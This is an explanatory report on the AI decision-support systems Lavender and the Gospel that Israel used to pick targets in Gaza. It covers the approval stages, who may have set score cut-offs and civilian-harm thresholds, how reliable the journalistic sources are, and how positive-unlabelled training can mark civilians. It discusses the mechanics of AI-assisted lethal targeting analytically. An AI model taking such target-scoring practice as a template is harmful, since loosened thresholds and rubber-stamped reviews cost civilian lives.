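# Who set the targeting thresholds for Israel's AI decision-support systems in Gaza

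## What do Lavender and the Gospel do, and how is a strike approved?

Since October 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used software to help choose whom and what to bomb in the Gaza Strip. The war began after Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 in which militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Two widely known programs are Lavender, which recommends people as targets, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures. Both are AI decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to human users, and neither fires weapons itself.

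What happens to a recommendation depends on several settings: how suspicious a person must look before the software marks him, how thoroughly somebody must check the result, how many civilian deaths an officer may accept, and how many targets the military wants by the end of the day. Each of these had a value in Gaza. The values may have been set by ministers, the high command, the intelligence units that owned the tools, the data scientists who tuned them, or junior officers on a shift. A value may also have drifted without anyone clearly choosing it.

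### What each system takes in and puts out

*‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, first brought the system to public notice. Intelligence officers told its reporter that Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100. The rating expresses how likely the person is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

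Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred Lavender's probable mechanism from a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The lecturer described a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the algorithm records of people the military already regards as militants, and of a far larger population whom nobody has classified. The algorithm looks for features the known militants share, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gives examples, including being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The lecturer did not name Lavender, and Human Rights Watch concluded only that he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

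If that is how Lavender works, its score measures how closely a person's data resemble the data of known militants. A high score is not enough to show that the person has done anything. No score separates fighters from civilians by itself, so someone has to choose the threshold.

Less is known about the Gospel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, described a system that processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could handle and recommends sites to bomb, including the private homes of suspected militants. The article's sources sorted the targets struck in Gaza into four groups: ordinary military objects such as weapons stores and rocket launchers; tunnels; the homes of operatives; and "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings whose destruction is meant to make the population put pressure on Hamas. In an early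 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, its analyst Noah Sylvia thought it more likely that the software flagged areas of interest and people then created the targets, because a program able to weigh every kind of intelligence and produce a finished target would be far ahead of anything other armed forces use.

The third tool, Where's Daddy?, only tracks people the military has already marked. Operators enter these people into the software, which follows their phones and sends an alert when one of them reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any further technical details. The organisation pointed out that a phone's location is a poor guide to its owner's, because people in a war zone lend, lose and swap their devices.

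The military describes the Gospel in similar terms. In a public account of its data technologies, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) wrote that the system fuses large datasets and suggests that analysts focus on physical objects more likely to belong to an armed group. It dated the first operational use to 2021. The accounts of Lavender differ more, since the IDF calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it predicts who is a terrorist. The accounts still agree that both tools exist, that analysts use them in the work that leads to targets, and that the rules require human involvement between a tool's output and a strike. Speed was also part of the purpose. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson credited the Gospel with helping to "produce targets at a fast pace", and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an essay on an international-law blog, observed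 that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The factual dispute about Lavender is over whether it attaches a likelihood to a person and whether officers treated its marks as decisions. Sylvia returned to the subject in mid-2024, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, and argued that the label matters less than it seems to, because even a tool that only correlates records is reasonably a decision-support system, and the analysts who rely on it need to know how it correlates them.

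### The bodies involved and who commands them

Targets originate in the Military Intelligence Directorate, which gathers and analyses intelligence for all the armed forces. Its written standard operating procedure binds every IDF intelligence officer and defines what may count as a target and how an analyst must establish it. Unit 8200 is part of this directorate. The Guardian's April 2024 report, as reprinted by Ednews, named the unit as Lavender's developer and compared it to the US National Security Agency.

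A separate body, the Target Administration Division, turns intelligence into a stock of targets. The military set it up in 2019 because the Air Force had run out of known targets within a few weeks in earlier wars. Aviv Kochavi, a former Chief of Staff, said the division has hundreds of officers and soldiers and is built on AI. Asianet Newsable reported that it is part of the intelligence branch. Rocking Robots, a technology site relaying the IDF's description, reported that it works with the intelligence arms of the Air Force, the Navy and Southern Command.

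Southern Command is the regional headquarters responsible for Gaza. The Air Force supplies the aircraft and has its own commander and planners. Southern Command, the Air Force and the head of the Military Intelligence Directorate all answer to the Chief of Staff, the highest officer in the IDF. Herzi Halevi was Chief of Staff when the war began, and Eyal Zamir has held the post since March 2025. Sylvia noted that targeting procedures are still believed to differ between sectors and between commanders in Gaza, so a decision attributed to "the army" may not have applied everywhere.

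Officers of the Military Advocate General's Corps, whom the military describes as independent, review intelligence and plans and give legal advice. A commander decides whether to strike.

Israel's Basic Law on the military, passed in 1976, subjects the army to the authority of the government, puts the defence minister in charge on the government's behalf and makes the Chief of Staff subordinate to the minister. Yoav Gallant was defence minister in October 2023, and a small war cabinet soon took over the direction of the campaign. The strike process that the military has described in public has no separate stage for the minister or the cabinet. But the IDF lists "policy" among the considerations that a commander must take into account, along with operational, humanitarian and legal ones, and adds that binding orders restrict his discretion further. Such policy must come from above the commander,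 but the IDF does not specify where.

### From a suggestion to a strike

The military gave the most detailed public description of the approval process in its own defence, after the documentary *NAZA* premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The film, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, includes testimony from anonymous intelligence personnel, and its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. A military source then briefed journalists on how a strike comes about, and JNS reported five stages in *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'*.

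Analysts first compile intelligence from intercepted communications, human informants and other sources. An intelligence officer who is not an analyst verifies it and decides whether to put the person or object forward for targeting. Different staff then plan the strike, and legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan. Next, an operational commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back for more work. The last stage is a real-time reassessment, in which the commander can change the plan or call off an approved strike if surveillance shortly beforehand reveals new information.

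i24NEWS (2026), in *IDF: ‘NAZA’ Documentary Misrepresents Gaza Targeting Process*, counted seven stages in the same briefing. The difference is mostly bookkeeping. The channel treated analysis and verification as two stages where JNS had one, and it added a review after the strike, in which a separate unit assesses the results. That last addition has some substance, since an assessment of who actually died is the obvious way for a military to learn whether its estimates were any good.

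David Israel (2026) explains in *Israeli military rejects documentary’s claims of deliberate civilian targeting* that collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians or civilian property in a military operation. A collateral damage estimate (in Israeli usage, the NAZA) is the number of civilians whom planners expect a particular strike to kill. Proportionality is the legal rule that forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The estimate is one input to this rule, but the law sets no permitted number, so an estimate of four deaths may be excessive for one target and not for another.

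In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF accepted that commanders must judge proportionality by what they know before a strike, regardless of its outcome, and must do so for each strike rather than for a whole category of targets. Both the IDF and i24NEWS place this assessment before the strike, but its exact timing is a little unclear. In i24NEWS's account, the commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage when making his decision, while the IDF lists the proportionality assessment among the steps that follow a target's approval for strike.

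The invented case below illustrates the process by combining the scoring that +972's sources described, which the military disputes, with the stages that the military set out.

Suppose a man of thirty lives with his wife, children and parents on the second floor of a four-storey building in Gaza City. He is in a chat group with two men whom the military already lists as militants, and he has changed his phone number twice in a year. Lavender rates him at 82. If the threshold is 85, no analyst opens his file. If it is 80, the software marks him, and an analyst has to examine the evidence independently, including whether the phone is really his and whether he holds a position in the armed wing or is a cousin of somebody who does. A second officer accepts the analyst's conclusion, and the man becomes a target. An operator then adds his number to a tracking tool, which will send an alert when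 the phone reaches the building.

The planners estimate that a heavy bomb at night would kill fourteen civilians and that a smaller weapon, aimed at the one flat in the early afternoon, would kill four, so they choose the smaller weapon. (The official who briefed i24NEWS stressed that an analyst may remember a high early estimate and never learn that a change of weapon or timing brought it down.) A legal adviser checks that the man fits the definition of a lawful target and adds the condition that the strike must not go ahead if more people enter the flat. The commander has to decide whether killing this man is worth four civilian lives. If four is more than an officer of his rank may approve, the file goes to his superior. Ten minutes before the planned strike, a drone shows two women and a child on the stairs, and the commander postpones it.

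Armed forces distinguish planned strikes, which draw on a bank of existing targets, from dynamic strikes, which are aimed at a target that has just appeared. Sylvia noted that dynamic strikes leave less time to estimate civilian deaths, that the rules for them are often looser, and that the IDF apparently shifted towards them as it used up its bank. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* described one such case early in the war, in which a sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops and a process at the Military Intelligence target bank finished within six minutes. Few people would object to that speed when a missile crew is about to fire. A strike on a man asleep at home is not urgent in that way, so his file could in principle go through every stage without being rushed.

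It is unclear how much time lawyers had to review each strike. In his first commentary, Sylvia wrote that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. By mid-2024 he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were in the opening weeks. He suggested that legal advice might have shrunk to a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths fell within an accepted rate. He inferred this from the number of strikes and had no inside evidence.

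### Four settings

Four settings could have determined whether the man in the example lived or died, even if no one had changed their mind about him in particular.

Lavender marks a person as a suspected militant if their score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off adds people who resemble known militants less closely. Sylvia argued that with a reliable system, a high cut-off protects civilians from mistaken identity, while a low one could amount to an indiscriminate campaign against a population. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, said Israeli military officers chose the cut-off, but did not specify their rank, their unit or whether anyone above them had to agree.

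The review standard is what a person had to check, and for how long, before accepting a recommendation. The written rules require an analyst to examine the recommendation independently, but one officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. Written rules are only part of the standard, because people also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. An analyst who has seen the software be right fifty times may not properly check the fifty-first name, even if his instructions have not changed.

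The civilian-harm threshold is a number of expected civilian deaths that determines either which strikes officers may approve or how senior the approving officer must be. Much of the later argument involves confusion between these two rules. Under a permission rule, a threshold of 20 (the figure that +972 reported for junior militants, and that the military denies) means that a strike expected to kill 20 or fewer civilians may go ahead. Under an escalation rule, a strike expected to kill more than 20 must go to a higher approval level, and an officer considering a strike at or below the threshold must still decide whether the expected deaths are proportionate. The official who spoke to i24NEWS said that an interviewee in the film had probably mistaken an escalation rule for a permission. The two rules differ in law, but they differed in practice only if officers considering strikes at or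 below the threshold weighed proportionality instead of just checking the number.

+972's sources had described something similar in 2023. They said that each target file lists the number of expected deaths, and that a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" would authorise strikes on all files marked five or fewer. One such directive can authorise or rule out strikes on thousands of files within hours. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", though Sylvia noted a wide gap between the numbers that Western militaries tolerated and those reported for the IDF.

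Target numbers, the quantity of targets that commanders demanded from the intelligence staff in a given period, affect both the review of each target and the cut-off score, though they look more like a management matter than a legal one. Suppose ten analysts work eight hours each, for a total of 4,800 minutes a day. If their superiors want 100 targets a day, the analysts can spend 48 minutes on each file; if their superiors want 1,000, they have less than five. Reviews can therefore become much less thorough without anyone changing the review standard. Higher demand also creates pressure to lower the cut-off score, because once analysts have gone through the highest-rated people, lowering it is the quickest way to find more names.

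Public argument about AI in war usually centres on who ordered a strike. Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, reported the IDF's formal answer of October 2026, which was that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide. Even if that was accurate for every strike of the war, it would not establish who chose a cut-off of 80 over 85, or who decided that a colonel could approve four expected deaths without calling a general. A commander reviewing a file decides whether to strike one building. Whoever set the values decided which files would reach him, how well anyone had checked them and how much harm he could accept on his own authority, and may never have seen the name of any target.

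Approving a strike and setting a threshold also leave different evidence. A strike should have a record that names the approving officer. The threshold might be documented in a written order, a revised procedure or a software configuration, but the only evidence might be what people on the shift remember understanding it to be.

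## Where does the information come from, and how close were the witnesses to the decisions?

Nearly everything the public knows about these settings comes from soldiers and officers who served in the war and spoke to journalists anonymously. Some of the journalists also read internal military documents, and the military has given its own account in statements and briefings. Much of the coverage repeats what intelligence officers told one reporter, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, so there are far fewer investigations than articles about them.

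### Abraham's sources

For their November 2023 investigation, +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed seven people who were serving or had served in Israeli intelligence. Among them were Air Force and military intelligence staff who had worked on operations in Gaza. They also used Palestinian testimony, data and documentation from Gaza, and official Israeli statements. The three sources who explained why the military bombs high-rises were describing earlier wars, in which they had planned or carried out such strikes. For October 2023, the article relied partly on official figures, such as the IDF spokesperson's count of 1,329 "power targets" among the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war.

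One statement about the new war bears directly on who set the rules, and it is secondhand. According to a source, a senior intelligence officer told his subordinates after 7 October that the goal was to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible, and the criteria on harming civilians loosened a great deal. This is evidence of what officers in that unit heard, but it doesn't show whether the senior officer loosened the criteria himself or passed on a decision from above.

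The witnesses for the Lavender article of April 2024 were closer to their subject. +972 Magazine described them as six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. That description could fit an officer who worked through Lavender's lists or one who helped tune it. As a group, the six said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, but the review time of about 20 seconds came from one of them.

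The Guardian published its own Lavender report at the same time. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, so the two reports rest on the same testimony and should count as one source. Human Rights Watch relied on press reports for its statement that officers chose the cut-off score, so it did not add a new witness on that point.

Abraham described his methods on +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. He approaches most of his sources himself and asks each to introduce him to someone closer to the subject. He may talk to a source for four to six hours, most of which never reaches print. Some talk because they feel guilty, while others see nothing wrong with their work and are happy to explain it. When he has only testimony, he wants at least three people to support a claim. He often has four or five, and has sometimes had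 twelve. A document can be enough if he has confirmed it is authentic.

Three witnesses is a sensible minimum, but finding them by referral weakens it somewhat. People who introduce one another have often served together, and three members of the same unit may all have heard the same briefing or rumour. Abraham also said his investigations focus on exposing war crimes, so they may have been less likely to include an officer who remembered long, careful reviews. But the sources who were proud of their work had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was.

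Israeli law requires outlets based in the country to submit articles containing new security information to the military censor. Abraham said that an officer goes through his text with him by telephone, paragraph by paragraph, and orders deletions. The outlet is not allowed to disclose what was removed, so readers may see a weaker case than the reporter had, for example five testimonies instead of seven. But permission to publish is not official confirmation, since the censor's job is to protect secrets.

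### The American investigations

The New York Times had more witnesses and more documents. Kingsley (2024) reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that the newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders among them with officers who knew their content. They also interviewed dozens of strike victims and used incident data from Airwars, a London conflict monitor, which gave them a check from outside the Israeli military.

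The records matter most for establishing who issued the orders. From them, the reporters could attribute two orders to the military leadership and date them to 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 and 10:50 p.m. the next day. The first allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Witnesses who remember working under a looser rule can seldom say when it was issued or by whom.

Kingsley also gave separate source counts for many of the claims, and they vary widely:

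- 17 soldiers and officials described the statistical model that officers used to estimate how many civilians were in a building.
- 16 described databases of suspected militants, one of them Lavender.
- 11 said the Air Force had used up much of its existing target bank within days.
- At least eight said that the amount of checking differed between units.
- Five said that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.
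- Three said that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him.

The IDF (2025) disputed several of the newspaper's findings. It wrote that the claim about Lavender came from three officers out of more than a hundred interviewees, that it knew of no such cases, and that relying on Lavender alone would breach its protocols. It added that the officers might not have known about later checks by commanders, and that it could not assess the credibility of people the newspaper had not identified.

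Comparing the three officers with the hundred interviewees is misleading, because many of the hundred probably could not have known how a particular intelligence unit confirmed that a man was a militant. The eight who said that checking varied are a better comparison. Their account is compatible with a few units relying on Lavender alone and others requiring much more evidence, such as overhearing the man talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. But three officers' accounts are too few to show how common it was to rely on Lavender alone, and the IDF fairly observed that the newspaper had not presented this as a general trend.

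Kingsley credited +972 with first reporting this use of Lavender, so the later investigation is partly a test of the earlier one by a different newsroom. It is a good test, but both newsrooms protect their sources, so outsiders cannot rule out that one officer spoke to both. Anyone interviewed after April 2024 could also have read the Lavender article, which may have shaped how they remembered or described their own unit. Neither problem affects an order written in October 2023.

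The Washington Post's investigation, also from December 2024, dealt mainly with the Gospel and the decade of development behind it. In the text NZ Herald republished, two people familiar with the operation said that AI refilled the target bank and let the campaign continue without interruption. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, cited a former military leader who had worked on the systems. It also described a senior officer placing recommendations in the target bank after an analyst vetted them. Somebody who helped build the software is a stronger witness on its design and purpose than on how closely analysts vetted its output in October 2023.

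The Associated Press investigated the technology companies that work with the Israeli military, and the Washington Post investigated Google's help for the IDF. Common Dreams reported on both investigations. They provide evidence about who supplied the computing but have little bearing on who chose a cut-off score.

### The film and its verification

The documentary *NAZA*, which the Guardian produced with JW Films, adds witnesses to Abraham's reporting, though not all of them are new. The synopsis in La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026) describes the speakers as the people who "designed and operated" the systems. Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor described them more narrowly in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), as 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, whom they had interviewed over three years. They had published some of the testimony almost immediately in +972, Local Call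 and the Guardian, so a viewer who recognises a claim from the 2024 article may be hearing the same person again. According to the NPR review that appeared as WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*, those outlets had already published much of the film's reporting.

The filmmakers hid the speakers in darkness and digitally altered their appearances and voices. Screen Daily described everyone on the rooftops where Abraham conducts the interviews as having passed the selection for the Intelligence Corps. It added that the corps had once selected Abraham, who left on conscientious grounds after a week's training, which the film does not mention. The Times of Israel (*NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*) inferred from the interviews that one man had helped to develop the machine-learning system for identifying Hamas members and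 that another had served inside Gaza in a combat or combat-support role. Screen Daily's description may therefore be too broad.

The main investigations compare as follows.

| Investigation | People interviewed | Reported roles | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine and Local Call, November 2023 | 7 | Current and former intelligence members, some from the Air Force | Same outlets as the Lavender article |
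| +972 Magazine and Local Call, April 2024 | 6 | Intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets | The Guardian used the same accounts |
| Kingsley, for the New York Times, December 2024 | More than 100 | Soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom helped to vet, approve or strike targets | Separate newsroom, with military records |
| Washington Post, December 2024 | Include two people familiar with the operation | A former military leader who worked on the systems is also among the sources | Separate newsroom |
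| *NAZA*, September 2026 | 24 on screen | Mostly intelligence officers | Some testimony had already run in +972, Local Call and the Guardian |

The Times of Israel criticizes the film for giving no age, pseudonym or military role for most speakers, and no date, location or second source for several of the strikes they describe. Having 24 speakers also suggests more agreement than there is, because they cover different subjects: one describes the system for identifying Hamas operatives, another the burning of homes, and a third Israel's efforts to block Palestinian diplomacy. The newspaper found English subtitles that were firmer than the Hebrew. A soldier who says that "Ahmad and his entire family" are at home is subtitled as saying that they will die, and a loosely worded memory of an approval for 500 deaths is subtitled as a definite one.

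An interviewee in the film puts Lavender's margin of error at 15 per cent, while Abraham's 2024 reporting put it at 10. The two speakers may have had different periods, software versions or definitions of an error in mind. Viewers don't know the date or the interviewee's job, so they cannot tell what explains the difference.

The newspaper also objected that the filmmakers had not asked the IDF to respond before release. The omission matters more for any strike the film describes for the first time than for Lavender, since the IDF had answered the main allegations about Lavender in 2024. A request for comment would have given the IDF a chance to identify any such strike and produce its own file on it.

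In September, the Guardian said the film's testimonies were true and came from confidential journalistic sources, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ producer slams Israeli response to film as ‘authoritarian,’ defends its content*. In October, it explained how it had checked them. Arab News reported that its checks included leaked classified documents, detailed verification of particular strikes and corroboration from confidential sources who do not appear on camera. The Guardian and its partners had interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the IDF's systems, including senior commanders directly involved in authorising strikes.

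If that is accurate, the film is based on considerably stronger evidence than it shows. The IDF's complaint that *NAZA* cites no directives or contemporaneous records could also be true, because the filmmakers may have used documents to check testimony without showing them. But outsiders can't confirm the checking themselves and have to trust the newspaper that produced the film.

### The dispute over access

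The IDF's central objection is that the film's interviewees were not in a position to know what they claim. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes the IDF's statement that they "usually refer to only limited, initial stages dealing with intelligence". The IDF said that operational bodies are responsible for planning and approving strikes, and that interviewees were often speculating when they talked about those stages. *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports a related complaint that the filmmakers left out many of the planners, legal advisers and commanders who take part in the process.

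According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the filmmakers declined to give the IDF a copy of the film, so it based its response on the account of a representative who had attended a public screening and on other public material. Jewish News described that account as notes. The IDF was therefore judging the interviewees' access largely from what its representative had heard them say. The word "usually" also allows for exceptions.

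ABC Color's *El equipo de 'NAZA' habló con más de 100 fuentes* (2026) reported that the Guardian called it false to portray all 24 as junior officers involved only in the early stages. The newspaper said the group included people who had worked in intelligence, operations and final authorisation. It also said that senior commanders were among the more than 100 people interviewed over three years, but did not say whether any of them appears on screen.

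In their essay for +972, the directors mentioned an officer who knew in real time, in hundreds of cases, that families were going about their lives at home, and who then gave the clearance to bomb them. The officer appears to be describing his own decisions, which suggests that some witnesses saw more than raw intelligence. But "clearance" could mean different things. An intelligence officer may clear a strike by confirming that the target is in the house, while a commander clears it by accepting the expected harm and ordering the attack. The directors did not specify which they meant, so it is unclear whether the officer can testify about proportionality.

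The Guardian's answer does not settle which source supplied each claim, or whether that person took part in the decision or had only heard about it. The Jewish Chronicle argued in an opinion piece hostile to the film that viewers need to know both, and that a list of credentials spread across 24 people is not enough. An interviewee who worked in final authorisation adds nothing to a claim about an approved strike if the claim came from an analyst two stages earlier. The article also argued that adding a hundred sources would not make someone who is repeating hearsay an eyewitness.

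That last argument is right about how the film presents a speaker, but it does not refute the claim itself. If an analyst repeats something he has heard, and a commander who was present confirms it to the Guardian off camera, the claim has good support even though the analyst is a poor witness to it. But the Guardian's statement does not match the off-camera sources to particular claims, so readers cannot tell which ones have that support. Kingsley's counts give readers at least some of this information, since three officers are the sources for one sentence and 17 for another.

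Other veterans of the process have contradicted the film under their own names, so readers can check who they are. The Jewish Chronicle cited Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a rebuttal drawing on strike discussions he took part in during the war. It also cited Sarit Zehavi, another reserve lieutenant colonel, who helped develop the military's method of assessing civilian harm and said the method was meant to reduce that harm. But Miron's experience is limited to the discussions he attended, and Zehavi's account of the method's purpose cannot establish how hurried officers used it in October 2023.

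### What each kind of source can establish

An analyst can testify to how long he spent on a name, what his superiors told him to check, and whether anyone ever sent a file back to him. He would know why a commander accepted four expected deaths for one strike and refused them for another only if he was present when the commander explained it.

The IDF's objection is therefore much stronger for some settings than for others. Lavender's cut-off score and the review standard both apply during the intelligence stage, so intelligence officers are the natural witnesses to them. A commander in an operations room may not know how long an analyst spent on a file. The civilian-harm threshold and the approval level apply later, once operational staff take over, and an intelligence officer may know them only from what colleagues told him or from what happened to the files he sent on. Analysts can also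 describe the pressure to produce more targets, but not necessarily where it began.

Even well-placed witnesses may know an instruction without knowing who decided it. Suppose a major tells ten analysts that the cut-off score is now 80. If all ten later confirm this, their agreement is strong evidence that the cut-off changed, but it does not show whether the major chose 80 himself, received it from the data scientists or was carrying out a general's order. Interviewing more analysts from the same shift would not help. Only the major, somebody above him or a written record could settle the question.

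A developer may be able to explain how the software calculates a score and who asked for a change, but know little about what officers did with the resulting list. A commander can give his own reasons for approving a strike, but he has an interest in making them sound careful. Official statements, such as the IDF's repeated references to "binding directives", are good evidence of what the rules require, but a unit may have ignored a directive, or its officers may never have read it. Palestinian testimony and casualty records can show who died and whether a known militant lived in the building, but not how many deaths the planners expected or who accepted the estimate.

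A written order is the best evidence of who formally set a threshold, because it can show who issued it and when. It still takes witnesses to explain how officers understood the order and whether they followed it. For the rules on risking civilians, New York Times reporters read the orders and spoke to officers who had worked under them. For the units that treated a listing in Lavender as sufficient proof, Kingsley cited the three officers but no order.

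## Who decided which people Lavender would mark as militants?

None of the main investigations names the person or office that set Lavender's cut-off score. Three decisions determine whom such a system marks. Someone has to choose which people the software will learn from as known militants, then which traits it will compare, and finally the cut-off. Either of the first two decisions can add thousands of names to the output, and the people who make them may never hear of a particular strike.

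A change of policy created the demand for such software. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the military had previously classed only senior operatives as "human targets", people it may kill at home even with civilians nearby. After 7 October it extended the category to every member of Hamas's armed wing. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, and intelligence staff did not know who many of them were. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The sources attribute the new policy to the army but do not say who ordered it.

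### How a list of known militants becomes a longer one

Most software that sorts things into two groups learns from examples of both. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that users have marked as spam and messages they have kept. Israeli intelligence had no list of confirmed civilians to set beside its list of militants. Positive-unlabelled learning works without one, in five steps:

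1. Analysts compile a list of people they already regard as militants.
2. Engineers turn the available data on everyone, listed or not, into traits that a computer can compare, such as the number of phones a person has used in a year.
3. The algorithm works out which traits are more common among the listed people than among everyone else.
4. It scores each unlisted person by how closely he resembles the listed ones, and ranks the population by score.
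5. Somebody picks a cut-off, and the software marks everyone above it.

The officer known publicly as Colonel Yoav, whose February 2023 lecture Human Rights Watch analysed, described a similar sequence. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that his unit starts with "original subgroups", works out their close circle of personal connections, calculates the relevant features and then ranks. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the input was a list of previously incriminated people, and that the system finished in seconds work that had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

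In the simplest version of the method, the algorithm estimates how likely a person with certain traits is to be on the list. That likelihood is lower than the person's chance of being a militant, because many militants are not on the list, so a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that someone is a militant. To estimate that chance, engineers divide the likelihood of being on the list by the share of all militants that they believe the list contains.

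Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with a particular set of traits have a 25 per cent chance of being on the list. If the list contains a third of all militants, these people have a 75 per cent chance of being militants. If it contains half, their chance is 50 per cent. Somebody has to estimate what share of militants the list contains, and changing that estimate can move a person across the cut-off without any new information about him.

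The conversion also assumes that the listed militants are typical of the unlisted ones, which B.'s account makes doubtful for Lavender. If Israel had mostly tracked senior operatives, the known examples would have been disproportionately senior, but the military wanted the software to find foot soldiers. Senior operatives' habits may also resemble those of some civilians. A battalion commander and a school principal both call many people and belong to many chat groups. It is not publicly known which version of the method Lavender's developers used, or how they dealt with this problem.

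Human Rights Watch concluded that the technique, when applied to a large population, relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This slightly overstates the problem, because an intelligence service can test the guesses by investigating a sample of the people it has marked, as +972's sources say Israeli intelligence did. But such a test measures accuracy only at the cut-off then in use and only by the checkers' definition of a militant. If the checkers count a police clerk as a Hamas operative, marking him will count as a success.

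### Who counted as a known militant?

A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, and that he did not consider these employees militants.

Training the system on the ministry's employees affects many more people than those employees. A rescue worker may call police officers and ministry officials all day and travel towards places that have just been bombed. If the algorithm receives a few hundred rescue workers as examples of militants, it will treat this pattern as a sign of militancy, and it may also give higher scores to ambulance dispatchers and municipal engineers. The source made the same point about communication profiles. He argued that even someone who thought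 the ministry's employees deserved to die should recognise that training the system on them made it more likely to select other civilians by mistake.

The military's targeting rule is narrower. According to the IDF, its procedure allows strikes on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who directly participate in hostilities. A ministry employee does not qualify merely because Hamas runs the ministry. If the source is right, the developers trained Lavender on a broader definition than the one analysts were supposed to apply to its results. There could be an innocent explanation, since some ministry employees may also have belonged to the armed wing and analysts may have had evidence about them. The source did not say how many ministry employees were in the data or what share of the examples they made up. The claim also rests on him alone, and it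 is unclear from the magazine's description whether he was a data scientist himself.

Human Rights Watch saw a similar risk in the law that Israel applies in the West Bank, where the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. It warned that Lavender's results would be biased if the system's developers had used equally broad definitions, but it had no evidence that they did. The +972 source provides some evidence of this, though it concerns ministry employees rather than human rights workers.

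Analysts, rather than engineers, may have chosen Lavender's training examples. The IDF says its tools use intelligence that analysts have already assessed and categorised. TecnoAndroid's *NAZA, il documentario sull’IA militare israeliana usata a Gaza*, an Italian article about the film, summarises a 2021 IDF document on Unit 8200's analysis centre. According to this summary, analysts give the software examples of known entities, and it returns a score for similarity or probability. This secondhand account fits the IDF's general description of its tools, but the article doesn't connect the process to Lavender's training data.

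If analysts supplied Lavender's training examples, they may have labelled a person "Hamas" years earlier for another purpose, such as mapping the Gaza government. An engineer who later needed several thousand examples could have imported the whole category. A civil defence worker could then have been included as a militant because nobody removed him from the list, without anyone having decided that he was one.

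### Which traits raised a person's score?

Yossi Sariel's book listed traits such as shared chat groups and frequent changes of phone but did not name Lavender. In a Washington Post investigation republished by NZ Herald, three people familiar with the systems said that similar traits could raise a person's Lavender score, as could being named in Hamas files.

Some of these traits are much stronger evidence than others. A man's name on a Hamas payroll is direct evidence of a connection to the group, although he may have been a paid teacher. Changing phones is a habit that militants might share with many other people. In a ranking system, several weak signs can together outweigh a strong one, so two men could have the same score even if the military has a document about one and only a pattern of phone use for the other.

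According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of operatives. They said it also marked people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A better set of traits might reduce the mistakes caused by similar communications, but mix-ups over names and phones are errors in identity data, which no weighting of the traits would fix.

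War also changes how well a trait indicates militancy. Human Rights Watch notes that on 13 October 2023 the military ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. After that, a change of address was a poor sign of militancy. So was a change of phone, which one of +972's sources said happens constantly in wartime. If engineers trained Lavender on peacetime data, some of the traits it used would have become less informative just as the military began to depend on it. It is unclear whether anyone retrained the system or dropped those traits.

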